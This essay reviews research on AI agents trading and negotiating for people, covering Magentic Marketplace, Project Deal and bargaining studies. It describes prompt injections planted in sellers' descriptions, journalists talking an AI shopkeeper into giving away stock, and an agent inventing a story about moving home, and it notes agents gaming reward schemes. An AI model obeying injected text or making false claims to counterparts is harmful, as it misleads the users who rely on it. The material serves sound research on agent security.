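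In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues argue that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. They think AI agents would be able to exploit a situation like the Flash Crash in more flexible ways than trading programs. They deliberately look for threats that few people have observed yet, so their work is better read as a forecast than as evidence.

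Several of the proposed safeguards have counterparts in trading.

| Proposal | Counterpart in trading | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pause agents, or return them to an earlier strategy, when their behaviour crosses a threshold (Hammond and colleagues) | Trading halts | Exploitation that is slow and steady |
| Let automatic monitors freeze suspicious agents and transactions, and send hard cases to people (Tomašev and colleagues) | Exchange surveillance | Conduct the monitors don't recognise |
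| Keep a tamper-proof record of what every agent does (Tomašev and colleagues) | Exchange records | The purpose of an action |
| Give each agent a lasting identifier, so that it can earn a reputation (Hammond and colleagues) | Exchange membership | An owner who behaves well for years and then cheats |

Hammond and colleagues also suggest controlling when different agents receive updates and limiting how many may interact at once. For finance, Kurshan and colleagues would give agents less freedom in hostile or fast-changing conditions. They would also use several kinds of monitors, so that a single attack could not take over all of them.

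Records can help exploiters as well as investigators. Sandwich bots on Ethereum work because everyone can see pending purchases. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to reveal less by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without giving away the facts behind it. An agent could prove that it can afford a $200 purchase without disclosing that its user would pay $500.

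### A marketplace run by agents

These proposals would matter most if AI agents really are easy to exploit. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested this in a simulated market that they built at Microsoft. Language models represented both the customers and the businesses, which were restaurants in one version and contractors in another. A customer's agent might look for crispy flautas at a restaurant with live music. It searches, questions the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays for one. The customer's gain is

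value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose the flautas cost $10 on average. Paying $9 at a suitable restaurant gives a gain of $11, while paying $9 at one without live music gives a loss of $9.

When the search returned the three best matches, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the maximum total gain. With a more realistic search, longer lists of results made most agents do worse. Going from three results to a hundred cut the customers' total gain by about 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

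Bansal and colleagues then added manipulative text to some businesses' descriptions. Some of it used tactics familiar from ordinary advertising, such as fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors. The rest was prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the model reading it. One example was an instruction to customers' agents to always choose a particular restaurant.

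Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business. GPT-OSS-20B came out after GPT-4.1 but was far easier to manipulate, so a model's size and general ability probably matter more than its age.

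Every model was also biased toward the first offer it received. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time and third offers almost never did, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Sellers could not trick Sonnet 4.5 with false awards, but in some conditions it took the first offer every time, so a seller could beat a better competitor by answering sooner. Such a bias would reward businesses for investing in speed, much as stale quotes reward fast traders.

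These results show that people can exploit AI agents, but not that agents will learn to exploit each other. The researchers wrote the manipulative text themselves, and no agent in the experiment learned from earlier deals. All these models were also more than a year old by December 2026.

### Bargaining over real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 of the AI company's employees let its Claude models trade their belongings for them. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The employees could not intervene once trading started. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

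Anthropic ran three other versions of the market, in which nothing was actually exchanged. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading one. This let Anthropic compare how well the two models bargained.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals per person with Opus instead of Haiku | About 2 more |
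| Price of the same item with Opus as the seller | $2.68 higher |
| Price of the same item with Opus as the buyer | $2.45 lower |
| Average price when Opus sold to Opus | $18.63 |
| Average price when Opus sold to Haiku | $24.18 |
| Fairness of Opus's deals, where 4 is perfectly fair | 4.05 |
| Fairness of Haiku's deals | 4.06 |

The average item sold for about $20, so an advantage of $2.68 was about 13% of the price. The two average prices in the table are weaker evidence because they may cover different goods.

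People hardly noticed when they had the weaker agent. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change how often it sold or what price it got.

Opus may have got a better bargain without modelling the rule that Haiku was following, so the better bargain does not prove exploitation. Opus asked for $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku asked for $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35, but Opus may have done better only because it chose a better opening price.

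Other research also suggests that more capable models bargain better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language models with a theoretically rational negotiator in talks over supply contracts. More capable models achieved more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that would leave them worse off than no deal.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino and colleagues tested whether an agent can profit from modelling another agent. Two agents negotiated the sale of a car, covering ten terms such as price, colour, delivery time and warranty. Each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered to it. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one or both agents a ranked summary of what the other wanted. They ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement with the model Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

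A shrewd seller who learns that the buyer badly wants a red car would offer red in exchange for a higher price. The selling agents often gave the buyer what it wanted without getting enough in return. When only the seller had information about the other side, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had any.

The researchers scored each side's outcome from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal). The two sides' combined score rose only from 1.096 with no information to 1.148 when both were informed. The first price mentioned influenced the final deal much more than the agents' priorities did. Making each agent name something to give and something to demand before every offer did not make the deals more efficient.

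This is the most direct evidence against the argument from trading, because the agents had an accurate model of the other side but failed to use it. But training could change that. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) cites work by Bergemann and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made language models better at one-to-one bargaining. It also finds that leading models fixate on the bids in front of them instead of looking for other buyers, much like the agents in Magentic Marketplace.

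*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes one way to do this training. Models first learn from selected examples of simulated negotiations and then practise for rewards set by fixed rules. Companies have an obvious reason to train their agents this way, so the failure that Cosentino and colleagues found may not last.

### When both sides gain from a deal

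Short-term trading is close to zero-sum, so one trader's profit is roughly another's loss, but many dealings between AI agents create a surplus. For example, a seller might accept anything above $30 for a broken bicycle, and a buyer might pay up to $80. At $38, the seller gains $8 and the buyer $42. At $65, the seller gains $35 and the buyer $15. Both are better off at either price than with no deal.

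This makes ruinous exploitation less likely, because a victim that recognises a bad deal can refuse it. A company that wants repeat business also has a reason to leave the other side satisfied. But milder exploitation is harder to notice when both sides gain from the deal. The seller who is happy to get $38 for the bicycle may never learn that $65 was possible.

Agents that share a task have even more reason to cooperate, since all of them gain if it succeeds, but they may still compete over the credit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest rewarding each agent for its useful contribution to the final result, but recognise that agents may find deceptive ways to earn rewards without doing the work.

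The contrast with financial markets is only partial, because a pension fund also gains from trading when it finds an investor who wants the opposite position. The fund may keep trading even though a faster firm takes a little of that gain each time.

### Dealing outside an exchange

Exchanges have common rules, identified members, full records and the power to stop trading. AI agents often deal with each other in places that have none of these. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. Within one organisation, the owner controls every agent. On a shared platform, several organisations agree on common rules. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and their owners must rely on public infrastructure and collective action.

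A stock exchange is most like the shared platform. Exploitation is probably more likely on the open internet, where a cheat can discard one identity and return with another. It is also harder to detect there, because each victim sees only its own deals. The regulatory oversight that Kurshan and colleagues propose depends on data from many firms. Financial regulators can demand such data, but nobody has similar authority over every agent that buys groceries or books hotels.

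A bad trade is less likely to spread its effects when agents deal without an exchange. In a stock market, all programs react to the same price, so one large sale can affect everyone within seconds. A bad deal over a bicycle doesn't change anyone else's price, and there is usually time to cancel before the buyer collects it. This protection would weaken if most agents used the same model or if negotiation became as fast as Tomašev and colleagues expect.

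Professional standards could take the place of some missing rules. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic is asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. But lawyers who break their profession's rules can lose their licence, while a negotiating agent's developer faces no equivalent penalty.

### Talk and promises

A trading program communicates mostly through its orders, while AI agents can ask questions, give reasons and negotiate in ordinary language. This helps an honest agent, which can ask a restaurant about parking instead of guessing, and explain why it needs a lower price.

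But people can also talk an agent into bad decisions. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The journalists needed only conversation, whereas the Oslo day traders had to find a flaw in how a robot responded to trades.

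Agents' statements about themselves are not always reliable either. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog apologised for its slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic thinks it was probably playing the part of a person online. The lie was harmless, but a false claim about another buyer could have raised a price. For now, conversation probably makes exploitation more likely, especially of weaker models.

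Agents might exploit one another less if they could make binding promises. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an agent that commits to deleting private information after a negotiation, which a person could not reliably do. But the ability to make binding promises also makes threats more believable, and others can take advantage of an agent committed to a fixed course. Agents might also let each other read their code, though Hammond and colleagues note that this has not yet found practical uses.

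### Would competition and repair be enough?

A sceptic can accept that AI agents have weaknesses and still doubt that exploitation will become a serious problem. The sceptic might argue that users will abandon an agent that keeps overpaying, developers will fix flaws that cost their customers money, and sellers that cheat will lose their reputations. Tomašev and colleagues also think that, with the right institutions, the lasting benefits of a good reputation could outweigh the quick profit from deceit. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents that exploit each other's weaknesses also force each other to overcome them, though the researchers worry about the capabilities agents may gain in the process.

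Some evidence supports this view. Timber Hill changed its robot, and the best models in Magentic Marketplace resisted tricks that worked on others. Some weaknesses are also simple to fix. A marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and show them to the customer's agent together, which would remove most of the reward for answering first, much as a batch auction does.

The sceptics' best evidence may come from Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees' agents traded books. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users. After a five-minute chat, an agent correctly picked which of two books its user would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But colleagues swapping books have little reason to cheat each other.

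Competition also works only if people notice that they are losing. Project Deal is worrying because the people with weaker agents thought their deals were just as fair. Similarly, a good reputation protects buyers only if sellers can't easily forge one. Two of the tactics in Magentic Marketplace were invented reviews and fake awards, and they worked on the weaker models.

Repair also takes time, and Timber Hill's robot kept its flaw for months. A flaw in a popular language model could affect a huge number of agents at once, but a single update could fix most of them, an advantage that separate trading firms never had. It is hard to predict whether developers would find the flaw before exploiters did, because the agents in these experiments did not deal with each other repeatedly and learn from their losses.
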